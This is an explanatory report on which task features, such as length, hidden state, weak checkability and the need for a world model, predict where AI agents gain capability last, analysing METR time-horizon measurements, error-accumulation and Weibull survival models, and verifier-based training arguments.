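# Which Task Features Predict Where AI Agent Capability Will Arrive Last

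## What it means for a capability to arrive last

AI agents become good at some tasks long before others that take a person the same amount of time. An agent here is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. Software called a scaffold runs the agent's commands and returns the results. To predict what agents will do next, and how soon they could do serious harm with little human help, forecasters need to know what determines the order in which agents become good at tasks. Agents fail more often on longer tasks, but length clearly doesn't fully explain the order.

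METR, a research non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, gave agents built on three 2024 models a few real issues from one of its own software projects (Kwa, West et al., *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, 2025). One issue required adding a missing folder-creation step to a data pipeline, and another required adding simple comments to ten Python files. Each took the project's maintainers about five minutes and outside contractors more than an hour. The agents consistently fixed the folder problem but failed the commenting task in all 30 runs.

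Later models do far better, but their results show the same split on longer tasks. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on GPT-5, an OpenAI model of 2025, succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a similar pattern across 26 models and 228 tasks. When a model attempted one task several times, all the attempts had the same outcome in 83% of cases. The figure would have been about 60% if success had depended only on task length, the model's general ability and chance. An agent that succeeds in half its attempts at two-hour tasks is therefore closer to one that can do half of the tasks than to one that has a 50% chance on each.

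A task's residual difficulty is the gap between agents' actual performance on it and the performance predicted from its length. Kwa and colleagues found that different models tend to do unexpectedly well or badly on the same tasks, which suggests that the cause lies in the tasks rather than in the quirks of any one model.

### Task length and the time horizon

Task length here means the time a skilled person needs, not the agent's running time. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

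METR measures human times by paying professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who average about five years' experience, to attempt the tasks with the same instructions and tools as the agents. It pays them bonuses for success and speed. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that one very slow person does not dominate the result. Nguyen and Fithian estimate that a task typically has only about four attempts, and for 29% of tasks METR had no valid human measurement and used an expert's estimate.

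These choices bias estimates of task length in opposite directions. Leaving out the failures makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, and people often failed more than half the time on the longer tasks. Hiring outsiders makes tasks look longer than they would be for staff. On METR's own issues, the maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster than the contractors. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong forum post, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with some of this uncertainty included. Counting the failed human attempts raised the models' scores by 28–47%, but the estimated pace of improvement changed by less than 10% in every variation. The pace is therefore fairly reliable, though the scores themselves are uncertain. METR may also have had more skilled people working on the harder tasks, which could distort the estimated pace, and the available data could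 not settle whether it did.

There is also a more basic worry about using time to measure difficulty. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview with a METR researcher, host Daniel Filan pointed out that multiplying two-digit numbers by hand and solving a simple differential equation both take a couple of minutes for people who can do them, though the equation is surely harder. Rein replied that METR wants to factor out expertise. Models already answer questions that very few people can, yet they fail at mundane errands. He suggested that the time a qualified person needs may track something closer to the number of actions a task takes, but he called this speculative, which seems right.

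With human times in hand, METR fits a curve for each agent. In the form that Nguyen and Fithian use, with the terms rearranged, it is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b · log2(h / t)))

where p is the chance of success, t is the task length, h is the agent's time horizon and b is the slope, which sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the logarithm is zero and p is one half. The time horizon is thus the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time.

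If b is 0.6 and h is 4 hours, a one-hour task is two halvings below the horizon, so the exponent is −1.2 and p is about 77%. A 16-hour task is two doublings above the horizon, so p is about 23%. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t shows that the agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 48 minutes, a fifth of the 50% horizon. METR (2026) gives the general rule in a note on its modelling assumptions. The horizon at success rate p is h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β), where β is the same slope in natural-log units, here about 0.87. In the original data, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so the example is realistic. At 99%, the same curve gives just over a minute, but METR has far too few tasks to test success rates that high.

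The curve is a simplification that fits some ranges of task length better than others. Nguyen and Fithian found that the time a task takes people predicts its difficulty for agents well across the whole range of METR's software tasks, but hardly at all for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes. This may be partly because, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spend between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions and working out how to submit. The reanalysis *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* objects that METR's method ignores the spread in difficulty among tasks of equal length, and concludes that the published 80% horizons are roughly ten times too long. If that is even partly right, the spread in difficulty matters as much as the average difficulty.

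A four-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can work alone for four hours. Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote METR's original paper, makes this point in a 2026 METR note on limitations, where he also says that people overstate how precise the measurements are. A four-hour horizon also doesn't apply to all four-hour work. In 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave examples of how far horizons differ between domains. The best systems then completed only a little over 40% of a set of simple computer-use tasks that took people about two minutes each, while models could pull facts out of texts that would take most people days to read.

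The measure became famous for its growth. Horizons on METR's software tasks doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, a rate METR (2026) confirmed when it enlarged its task suite. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

### The candidate features

Six properties of tasks recur in explanations of why agents lag. METR's researchers add up 16 yes-or-no items into a "messiness" score for how far a task departs from a clean, well-specified, automatically graded one. The last column shows which of those items come closest to each property.

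| Feature | Meaning | Everyday example | Closest messiness items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | The time a skilled person needs | Painting a house instead of a door | None; METR measures it separately |
| Hidden state | Facts that decide the outcome but that the agent cannot see at the moment and must remember, infer or go and find | Answering an email about a chat in the corridor | Information seeking required |
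| Timing dependence | The result depends on when the agent acts, because the world moves while it thinks | Merging into fast traffic | Dynamic environment; real-time coordination |
| Novelty | The task needs rules, methods or ideas missing from the agent's training and from the material it has | Learning a board game after someone has lost the rules | Novel situation |
| Need for a world model | The agent must predict what its actions will do, using an internal representation of how things work | Deciding which wall of an old house can come down | Difficult counterfactuals; irreversible mistakes |
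| Weak checkability | Testing for success is slow, costly or inexact, for the agent at work or for its trainers | Choosing a school for a child | No provided verification; not purely automatic scoring |

These features can overlap. The email example comes from Epoch AI, which asked why writing emails was still a human job even though each one takes only minutes. The model could write well enough, but it had no access to hidden state, such as what two people had said to each other last week or whether the recipient wanted the job on offer. Better writing can't make up for that missing information. However, an agent that has to work out how an unfamiliar office runs before it can answer is also building a world model and dealing with a new setting.

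METR's "novel situation" item is a looser match than it looks for tasks that need an idea absent from a model's training data. It records whether some unusual constraint makes the task harder or less routine. A person can judge that by reading the task, but outsiders usually cannot tell whether the needed idea was in the training data.

Checkability matters both to the agent doing a task and to the developer training it. An agent that cannot test its own work does not know when to stop or what to fix. Kwa and colleagues name two tasks as among the hardest for their length, and both require the solver to guess a hidden function that is costly to probe. A developer who cannot test the agent's work has trouble training the next one. The first problem limits agents today, while the second could slow their improvement.

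### A gap in level and a gap in rate

The most important distinction in this section for forecasts is between a gap in level and a gap in rate. A feature creates a gap in level when agents now succeed less often on tasks that have it but improve on them as fast as on other tasks. If the feature slows the improvement itself, the gap is in rate.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that agents have a horizon of 16 hours on clean coding tasks and 2 hours on tasks with a lot of hidden state, and that both horizons double every 3.6 months. The second horizon is three doublings behind the first, so it reaches any given length 3 × 3.6 = 10.8 months later. This delay is the arrival lag, the time between agents reaching a given success rate on one class of tasks and reaching it on another. If both horizons keep doubling at the same rate, the lag stays at 10.8 months.

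If the second class doubles only every 7.2 months, it needs 3 × 7.2 = 21.6 months to reach the first class's current 16 hours. By then the first class has doubled six times and reached 1,024 hours, about six months of full-time human work, and the ratio between them has grown from 8 to 64. Each further doubling in the length of the target task adds 3.6 months to the lag.

Which feature comes last can therefore depend on the length of the task. If a third class had no gap today but the slow doubling time, capability would arrive there well before it arrived in the class with the fixed eightfold gap, for tasks a little beyond the current horizon. For tasks eight times longer than the current horizon, it would arrive in both classes at the same time, and for longer tasks it would arrive later in the third class. A single round of testing today would rank the two classes in the wrong order for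 those longer tasks.

Kwa and colleagues make the same point about their own forecast. Starting from a model with a 39-minute horizon and a doubling time of 218 days, they get a one-month horizon after 4.8 years. Halving the starting horizon adds 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time adds 4.8 years.

Reliability is the clearest measured case of a gap in level rather than in rate of improvement. The 80% horizon was around five times shorter than the 50% horizon, but in the original data they doubled at nearly the same rate, every 204 and 207 days respectively. At the current pace, a fivefold gap amounts to a lag of a little over eight months. Messiness looked similar on METR's early tasks, where agents succeeded less often on messier tasks but improved at about the same rate.

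Weak checkability is the main suspected cause of a gap in the rate of progress, because of how models are trained. Much of the recent gain in coding and mathematics came from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever scored well. This requires a way to score each attempt, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays the concern that the method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Epoch AI, in a study of whether progress has sped up, also warned that tasks with hard-to-verify answers may not have shared in the acceleration it found. This remains uncertain because the study's measures leaned towards programming and mathematics.

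Both gaps could exist at once. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark-based estimates with figures from inside OpenAI and Google, and calculated that 80% horizons were 33 and 41 times shorter in real use, with the gap growing. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at the current pace real use would trail the benchmarks by 18 months even if the gap stopped growing. But the comparison is between two different kinds of estimate, and real work differs from benchmarks on nearly every feature in the table above, so these figures can't be used to identify which feature is responsible.

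### Why the features are hard to tell apart

Long tasks tend to be difficult in other ways too. A week-long project involves more to remember than an hour-long one, more chances to encounter something new, and a result that is harder to grade. Kwa and colleagues found this pattern in their task suite, where messier tasks tended to be longer and very few short tasks scored high on messiness. If agents fail at long, messy tasks, we can't tell from the data alone whether length or messiness caused the failure.

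*How to game the METR plot* also points out that the original suite had just 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which the best models of 2025 were improving. That is too few to separate the effects of six features. Some features also hardly vary in the suite. METR needed tasks that a program could score, so every task is scored automatically, most environments change only when the agent acts, and no task involves working with other agents. A study of these tasks might find no effect of timing only because timing hardly varies among them.

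A subtler problem is that the time people take on a task already reflects its other features. Hidden state slows people down too. The contractors who took more than an hour over a five-minute repair spent most of that time learning what the maintainers already knew. So a researcher who adjusts for task length and then estimates the effect of hidden state will measure only how much more it hurts agents than people.

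In a small experiment by Kwa and colleagues, a change that more than doubled the time people needed for a task made it easier for an AI agent. The task was to find a fact buried in a folder of research papers. The researchers gave the files and folders meaningless names and made the question vaguer about where to look. People's time rose from 24 minutes to 53, while the success rate of an agent built on OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. The original question had mentioned an "AR report", and the agent often searched for that exact phrase, found nothing because the file used "ARA report", and guessed. Without the misleading name, it searched more widely. Because the researchers changed the file names and the wording together, the experiment does not isolate the effect of hidden state.

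Different kinds of evidence address these problems in different ways. Theory can work out what a feature would do if it acted alone. For instance, if an agent had a fixed chance of a fatal error for each minute a task takes a human, length alone would make success fall, but only data can show whether real agents behave this way. Statistical studies of existing benchmarks adjust for length mathematically, which works only to the extent that the features vary separately. Controlled experiments change one feature and hold the rest constant, but their tasks are artificial. Most also test a single generation of models, so they measure current capability but provide little evidence of how fast it is improving. Benchmarks built around one feature can show how fast a weakness is closing because developers run them on every new model, but they don't always isolate that feature. A game with unknown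 rules, for example, usually has hidden state as well as novelty.

People can grade work that no program can score, but this is slow and the results depend on who does the grading. When METR had people mark solutions to its internal issues, the maintainers' marks correlated at 88–91% and the contractors' at 50–60%. Company records of agents at work include real jobs with all the task features present at once, but staff choose which tasks to give the agents and learn to keep back the ones agents get wrong.

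## What theory predicts about hard tasks

Three main theories could explain why agents fail at some tasks and not others. Errors may accumulate, because each extra step is another chance to fail. Agents may lack information that the task depends on. Or developers may be unable to train models well on work they cannot score. These explanations are compatible, and each is probably right about some tasks, but they lead to different predictions about which tasks agents will master last and whether today's gaps will widen.

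### Errors that accumulate

The philosopher Toby Ord set out the simplest model of accumulating errors in Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose a task is a long chain of steps, the agent has to get all of them right, and its chance of failing is the same for every minute that the task takes a person. If the agent gets through one minute with probability s, it gets through t minutes with probability s^t. Let h be the task length at which that probability is one half. Then s = 2^(−1/h), and the chance of completing a task of length t is

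S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

This is the equation for radioactive decay, with the agent's 50% time horizon h as the half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a four-hour horizon would complete 25% of eight-hour tasks and about 6% of 16-hour tasks. In this model, an agent with a 50% chance of getting through one day's work has only a 25% chance of finishing a two-day project, because it has to get through both days.

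Setting S(t) to 0.8 and solving for t gives an 80% horizon of h · log2(1/0.8), or about 0.32h, so the 80% horizon should be roughly a third of the 50% horizon. METR's measured gap is closer to fivefold. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original data, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes. Ord considered this ratio of about a quarter close enough to the prediction given the noise. But the gap was at least fourfold across the original data, and noise alone would not push every model in the same direction.

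A few failures on very easy tasks can strongly affect the measured gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, had a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of just over one hour. METR then altered the data so that the model succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell to 9 hours, while its 80% horizon rose to a little over 2 hours. The gap shrank from roughly tenfold to roughly fourfold because the fitted curve no longer had to flatten to account for failures on easy tasks.

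Ord's model does better on the pace of progress. If a new AI model halves the failure rate at every point of a task, its horizon doubles at every success rate. That would explain why METR's 50% and 80% horizons grew at nearly the same speed. Forethought estimated that, with horizons doubling every seven months, the 80% horizon trails the 50% horizon by about one year, and the 99% horizon trails it by about four. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months, those lags would be about six months and just under two years.

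METR has since found some support for a fixed gap. It tested how well several curves predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fitting, and the best was a version of its usual curve with one slope shared by all models. With a shared slope, the ratio between the 80% and 50% horizons is the same for old and new models.

### Failure rates that fall

The assumption of a constant failure rate has not survived. Gus Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, a standard tool for studying survival, which allows the risk of failure to change over time. Human mortality is a familiar case of changing risk. It is high in infancy, then low for decades. With h still standing for the 50% horizon, the Weibull curve can be written as

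S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

When k is 1, this is Ord's constant-rate model. When k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on, so an agent that has got through the early part is less likely to fail in the next minute than it was at the start. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model he tested. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. This convinced Ord to give up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026).

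The new curve also fits the measured reliability gap. It puts the 80% horizon at h · 0.32^(1/k), so a fivefold gap corresponds to a k of about 0.7, which is inside Hamilton's range. The table shows what each curve implies for an agent with a four-hour horizon. METR's curve uses the slope of 0.6 from the earlier example, and the last column assumes a human-like k for the agent.

| Task length | Constant rate (k = 1) | Falling rate (k = 0.6) | METR's curve | Falling rate (k = 0.37) |
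|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 96% | 88% | 92% | 78% |
| 1 hour | 84% | 74% | 77% | 66% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 6% | 20% | 23% | 31% |
| 64 hours | 0.002% | 3% | 8% | 14% |

For a given horizon, a low k therefore means more success on very long tasks and less on short ones. Hamilton found no clear relationship between k and model size. Bigger models failed less often overall, but the shape of their curves stayed about the same. If that continues, people will keep an advantage on projects far longer than the horizon even after agents match them at the 50% mark. Ord and Hamilton are rightly cautious about this. Ord expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a more human-like k, because its 50% horizon was excellent and its 80% horizon only average. Hamilton's estimate showed no such change, and Ord could not explain why.

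The data also aren't enough to tell whether the Weibull curve is better than METR's. In Hamilton's comparison of 14 language models, each curve fit better for seven. The curves are nearly the same in the middle but differ greatly at the extremes, where, according to Ord, the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as METR's. Hamilton estimated that distinguishing them on very easy tasks would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, and METR has about 230.

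k also doesn't necessarily describe how agents behave during a run, because METR's data record how long each task takes a person and whether the agent succeeded, but not when it went wrong. A mix of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, can produce the same curve as a failure rate that falls during the run. For example, if an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and 16 hours on the other half, it completes 45% of four-hour tasks and 25% of 16-hour tasks. A single constant rate fitted to the four-hour result would predict only 4% at 16 hours. The failure rate appears to fall because the successes on longer tasks come almost entirely from the easier kind.

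Ord raised the same possibility about people in his original essay. Human success also fell more slowly than a constant failure rate would predict, but a group of strong and weak engineers would show the same pattern even if no individual became less likely to fail as the work went on. For agents, good evidence supports the mixture explanation, since repeated attempts at the same METR task usually have the same outcome. A k below 1 does not by itself show that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on.

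In *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Cozmin Ududec generalised the chain of steps by letting the steps differ in difficulty and letting the chance of getting each one right depend on what came before. Total risk then grows as some power of task length, with separate adjustments for the model and the task. This version accounted for patterns in how different models' results resemble one another that METR's curve had missed. It did not account for the way results on certain tasks rise and fall together, so something about the tasks besides length still needs explaining.

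### Other reasons for failure on long tasks

A single failure rate per human minute also cannot explain the differences between domains. In January 2026, METR reported that horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, while horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceived screens poorly. Giving each domain its own rate would fit these figures, but it would not explain what sets the rate.

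In the LessWrong post *5 hypotheses for why models fail on long tasks*, a researcher who worked on METR's original paper offers several explanations. One is that random errors accumulate, which the researcher accepts as a partial explanation. Another is that long tasks are less well defined. A one-minute coding task may be a single database query, whereas a month-long project usually involves talking to the people who want the software and writing code that others can maintain. Long tasks may also need specialised know-how that is hard to look up. The researcher thinks this is unlikely to explain failures on METR's suite, where models seem to have plenty of expertise, but finds it more plausible for large projects in general.

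The remaining two hypotheses concern what happens during a run. First, an agent on a long task works from a record of its own earlier output, which may reach tens of millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) and look unlike anything in its training. If the record contains mistakes, the model may make more. By itself, this effect would make the failure rate rise during a run, so simple versions of the hypothesis fit poorly with a k below 1. Experiments that lengthen tasks can test the hypothesis more directly. Second, agents may manage time and resources badly. A good result in an eight-hour machine-learning experiment depends on how the agent divides up the remaining time and computing power, but models often misjudge how long things take or persist with a failing approach.

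If agents fail long tasks only because of random errors, they should improve on all long tasks as they become more careful. If they fail because of poor judgment, a long but well-specified task should be much easier for them than a long and vague one. METR tries to exclude long tasks that split neatly into short ones, so its suite is not well suited to studying pure chains of independent steps.

Ord's model also treats every error as fatal, but agents can sometimes catch their mistakes. Suppose an agent makes one serious error per hour of human work and catches 90% of them in time. Its rate of fatal errors is 0.1 per hour, which gives a half-life of about 7 hours. If it catches 99%, the half-life is about 69 hours. Small improvements in catching errors can therefore lengthen horizons greatly, and capability should arrive late on tasks where errors are hard to notice or undo.

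### Missing information

Some failures come from missing information rather than carelessness. For example, a door might have a button, a handle and a hidden switch that is equally likely to be up or down. If the switch is up, the button opens the door and the handle jams it. If the switch is down, the handle opens the door and the button locks it for good. An agent that has no clue to the switch's position will succeed half the time, however well it reasons.

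Now there is also a faulty lamp that shows the switch's position correctly 80% of the time, with each reading independent of the last. The agent can keep a belief state, meaning a probability for each hidden possibility given everything it has seen and done. It starts at 50% for "up". One "up" reading raises this to 80%, and a second raises it to 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 94%. A "down" reading after the first "up" would return it to 50%. If the agent keeps looking until one answer leads by two readings, it will choose correctly 94% of the time, after about three readings on average. If it acts on a single reading, it will be right 80% of the time.

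The differences grow when a task has several such doors. With five in a row, the patient agent gets through all of them 74% of the time, the hasty one 33%, and an agent without a lamp 3%. Better models can learn to look more often and to remember what they saw. But without a lamp, no model can do better than a coin toss at each door, so better reasoning won't close the gap if nobody wrote down the fact that an agent needs.

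Researchers call such settings partially observable. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) gives the standard definition. The environment has a set of true states, a set of actions, probabilities for how each action changes the state, and probabilities for what the agent observes in each state. Two different states may look identical to the agent. A correct belief state contains everything from the past that the agent needs to choose well, but it can be very large. Twenty unseen yes-or-no facts that depend on one another have more than a million combinations. On a long project, an agent can only approximate the correct belief state, and it has to decide which facts are worth checking.

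Acting at random sometimes helps. In one of Cifuentes's examples, two states look the same but need different actions to reach the goal. An agent that always takes the same action in both never gets there, while one that chooses at random eventually does. This works only because a wrong action does no harm, whereas at the door with the hidden switch, the first wrong action ends the task.

### Models of unfamiliar worlds

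An agent that can see everything still has to know what its actions will do. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment, which it defines as a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another.

The theorem assumes a simple world with a finite number of states, where the agent can reach any state from any other and the rules never change. The agent sees the true state at all times and always acts the same way in the same circumstances. Each goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences, where n is called the depth. For each goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance, where δ is its failure rate relative to an ideal agent.

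The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose you want to know how likely someone thinks a bent coin is to land heads. You offer a choice between "at most k heads in 100 tosses" and "more than k heads", and raise k until the person switches from the second bet to the first. The switching point reveals their estimate. Richens and colleagues do the same with goals. One first action commits the agent to a goal in which some outcome occurs at most k times in n attempts, and another commits it to the opposite. The agent's choices reveal the probability of that outcome to within

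√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where P is the true probability. If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the possible error is about 0.25 at depth 10 and 0.075 at depth 100. Making the goals four times deeper roughly halves it. Even an agent that achieves only a tenth of the ideal success rate must have an accurate model if its goals are deep enough, with a possible error of about 0.07 at depth 1,000.

Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent can be perfect at shallow goals, which concern only the immediate result of its next action, without its behaviour revealing anything about the probabilities. The need for a world model therefore comes from the depth of the goals. This fits the idea that agents can handle short tasks in an unfamiliar setting long before they can run a long project there. However, depth is measured in sub-goals, not hours of human work, and a task that takes a person a week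 may have fewer sub-goals than one that takes an hour.

The paper tests a simplified method on small random worlds with 20 states and five actions. As the agents trained on more experience, they could handle deeper goals, and the average error of the recovered models fell at about the rate the theorem suggests. This held even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions.

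The result has serious gaps as a basis for forecasting. It shows that a model exists in the agent's behaviour, but not that the agent uses it to plan. It permits large relative errors about rare events, which may be the events that ruin a long project. It also doesn't establish how much training an agent needs to learn the model. Richens and colleagues argue that where existing data are not enough, agents must learn by acting, at whatever speed the world responds. That would slow progress in domains where actions take a long time to show results. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that a useful model captures only the properties that matter for its purpose, so an agent doesn't need to model everything.

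The original theorem also leaves out hidden state, which most real offices have in abundance. Cifuentes extended it to partially observable worlds and to agents that act partly at random, but the goals in this extension refer to the true states of the world, so an agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. After the first choice, the best strategy for the goals in the proof is to wander at random, which works because there is no penalty for taking a long time. Cifuentes notes that a time penalty might make the result false. There is still no theorem about what an agent must learn to work quickly and well with facts it cannot see.

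### Training that follows feedback

The third explanation concerns how developers train agents. Reinforcement learning needs a score that distinguishes good attempts from bad ones. If every attempt gets the same score, or the score is mostly noise, the agent learns little. If scoring one attempt takes a month, the developer can run very few rounds of training.

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025), turned this into a general prediction, that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how easily people can verify solutions. Wei lists five conditions that help:

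- People agree on what a good solution is.
- Checking one solution takes seconds.
- Developers can check many solutions at once.
- The check tracks true quality closely.
- The score can rank solutions, not just pass or fail them.

A sudoku is slow to solve but quick to check, whereas a claim about a new diet takes a moment to propose and years to test. Wei also stresses that people can make a task easier to check by doing some work in advance, such as writing an answer key for a mathematics problem or a good set of tests for a program.

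Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, and most benchmarks are easy to check. This is weak support because researchers rarely build benchmarks from work they can't check, which leaves almost no comparison group. The reasoning about training is more convincing, and it also applies to METR's results. METR acknowledges that developers can turn any automatically graded task into a training exercise, so horizons measured on such tasks probably overstate what agents can do on other tasks.

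In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research argued in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that agents are best at software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. He estimated that the 50% horizon of public models on such tasks was between a month and several years, around 20 times longer than on METR's suite, whereas he had expected a gap of about four times. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a 20-fold gap is a lag of roughly 16 months.

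METR's tasks are also scored automatically, so the difference can't be only that developers can score one kind and not the other. Greenblatt's explanation is that the agent can also test its own work as it goes. It writes tests, runs them, fixes what fails and repeats, so most mistakes do no lasting damage. He believes this helps more than developers' ability to train on the task. In his view, the drop from tasks agents can check themselves to tasks only developers can check is much bigger than the further drop to tasks that are hard for anyone to check.

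If tests catch nearly every mistake an agent makes on a type of task, its horizon on those tasks can grow without any obvious limit. Greenblatt thinks each doubling on these tasks has become easier than the one before. The horizon would then grow faster on them than on other tasks.

His evidence comes largely from his own trials. On two software projects that would take 3 to 30 person-years, his agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code quality was low. On a hard AI research task that was just as easy to check but depended more on good ideas, they made between a few days and a little over a week of progress. This contrast supports his point about new ideas. However, the trials cover only a handful of undisclosed projects, for which he built the scaffold and wrote an hour or two of guidance. An early statistical test on METR's suite also gave little support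 for the claim.

The 20-fold gap may also exist because tasks that are easy to check are often easy to divide. For example, a large team could rebuild an existing program that comes with thousands of tests by giving each member one failing test and a few days to work on it. Nobody would need to understand the whole program. An agent that succeeds at a project like this may have shown only that it can do many short tasks, rather than one long one. In that case, more training on checkable work would help less with projects that are hard to divide.

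### Whether skill carries over

The main reply to the argument from checkability is that agents may transfer what they learn. People who become good at mathematics through exercises with answer keys can often use the same habits on open problems. The theorem about world models by Richens and colleagues suggests one way agents could do this. They argue that an agent trained to do well on a varied set of simple tasks must learn how its environment works, and that this knowledge could in principle support tasks it never trained on.

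The line between checkable and uncheckable tasks is also blurry. Kim observes in *rethinking verifiability* that a problem nobody can check directly may resemble others with known answers, or may contain parts that an agent can check. For example, a business plan has no answer key, but an agent can check its arithmetic and whether the suppliers named in it exist.

Greenblatt is less optimistic about judgment, or "taste", the ability to make good decisions in cases that are not straightforward. He finds that it currently transfers poorly between domains. He thinks that outside heavily trained areas it improves mainly through pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, and he guessed that pretraining progress was two to three times slower than AI progress overall. He thought pretraining might speed up in 2026, which would weaken the prediction that judgment will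 lag.

The disagreement is about how much skill carries over from checkable tasks to uncheckable ones. Suppose that each doubling of the horizon on checkable tasks brings a fraction f of a doubling on uncheckable ones. If f is 1, both horizons grow at the same rate and the uncheckable one stays behind by a constant factor. If f is a half, the uncheckable horizon takes twice as long to double, as in the earlier example of 3.6 and 7.2 months. Greenblatt's guess about pretraining would put f between a third and a half, but nobody has measured it well.

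### How the predictions differ

The three explanations' predictions differ most clearly for tasks of unequal length, such as a month spent rebuilding a program that comes with a full set of tests and an hour spent settling a dispute between two colleagues. If only accumulating errors mattered, agents would learn to settle the dispute first. The other two explanations predict the opposite, because the dispute depends on facts the agent can't see and has no quick test of success. Greenblatt's results on large software projects suggest that ranking such tasks by length alone gives the wrong order.

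| Explanation | Level: where agents do worse now | Rate: where they improve more slowly | Order: what arrives last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors accumulate | Long tasks and tasks that demand high reliability | Nowhere, if failure rates fall evenly; elsewhere than on tasks where agents learn to catch their errors, if they do not | The longest tasks, especially those with mistakes that are hard to notice or undo |
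| The agent lacks information | Tasks with hidden facts, and deep goals in unfamiliar worlds | Tasks whose facts nobody recorded, and worlds that agents can learn only by slow trial | Long projects in unfamiliar settings where looking is costly or impossible |
| Training follows feedback | Tasks on which agents cannot test their own work | Tasks that developers cannot score, unless skill carries over fully | Work that depends on judgment or new ideas and has slow or disputed results |

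## Statistical studies of METR's task suite

Researchers can test these predictions with little extra work by using METR's record of finished runs. Every task has a length and many models have attempted it, so researchers can look for properties shared by the tasks that are harder than their length suggests. The original suite had 170 tasks. HCAST, a collection of software tasks, supplied 97 of them, lasting from one minute to 30 hours. Seven came from RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour machine-learning research problems. The other 66 were single steps of a software developer's work, each taking 30 seconds or less.

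Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of task length accounted for about 80% of the variation in average success. Much of this predictive power comes from the suite's huge range of lengths, from three-second questions to projects that take a full working day. Agents' results still vary a lot among tasks of similar length.

### The messiness study

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues tried to explain some of that variation with the messiness score. They checked each HCAST and RE-Bench task for 16 properties that they expected to affect agents' performance and to be more common in real work than in their suite. The properties fall into five rough groups.

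| Group | Items |
|---|---|
| Origin | The task comes from real life; an unusual constraint makes the situation novel |
| Cost of mistakes | Some resource is limited; the agent cannot easily reset the environment; it can make irreversible mistakes; something, such as an opponent, exploits weak play |
| Changing or confusing surroundings | The environment changes by itself; the task needs real-time coordination; it is hard to tell what would have happened without a given action |
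| Unclear success | Scoring is not purely automatic; the instructions do not spell out the scoring; the agent gets no means of checking its work; the solution must also work in cases that the instructions do not mention |
| Demands on the agent | It must seek out information; it must modify itself; it must improve its own abilities |

The mean messiness score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. METR estimates that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, so the study has no data on work that messy.

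Each additional point of messiness was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than the task's length predicted. Messiness accounted for roughly a quarter of the variation in success rate that length did not explain.

This penalty can be converted into a rough delay. On a METR curve with a slope of 0.6, making a task about 1.45 times longer would also lower an agent's success rate from 50% to 42%. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, a new model would make up the difference in about two months. Five extra points would lower the success rate from 50% to 10%, as would making the task almost 13 times longer, and the delay would be about 13 months. These figures apply an average over old and new models to a single agent, so they are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

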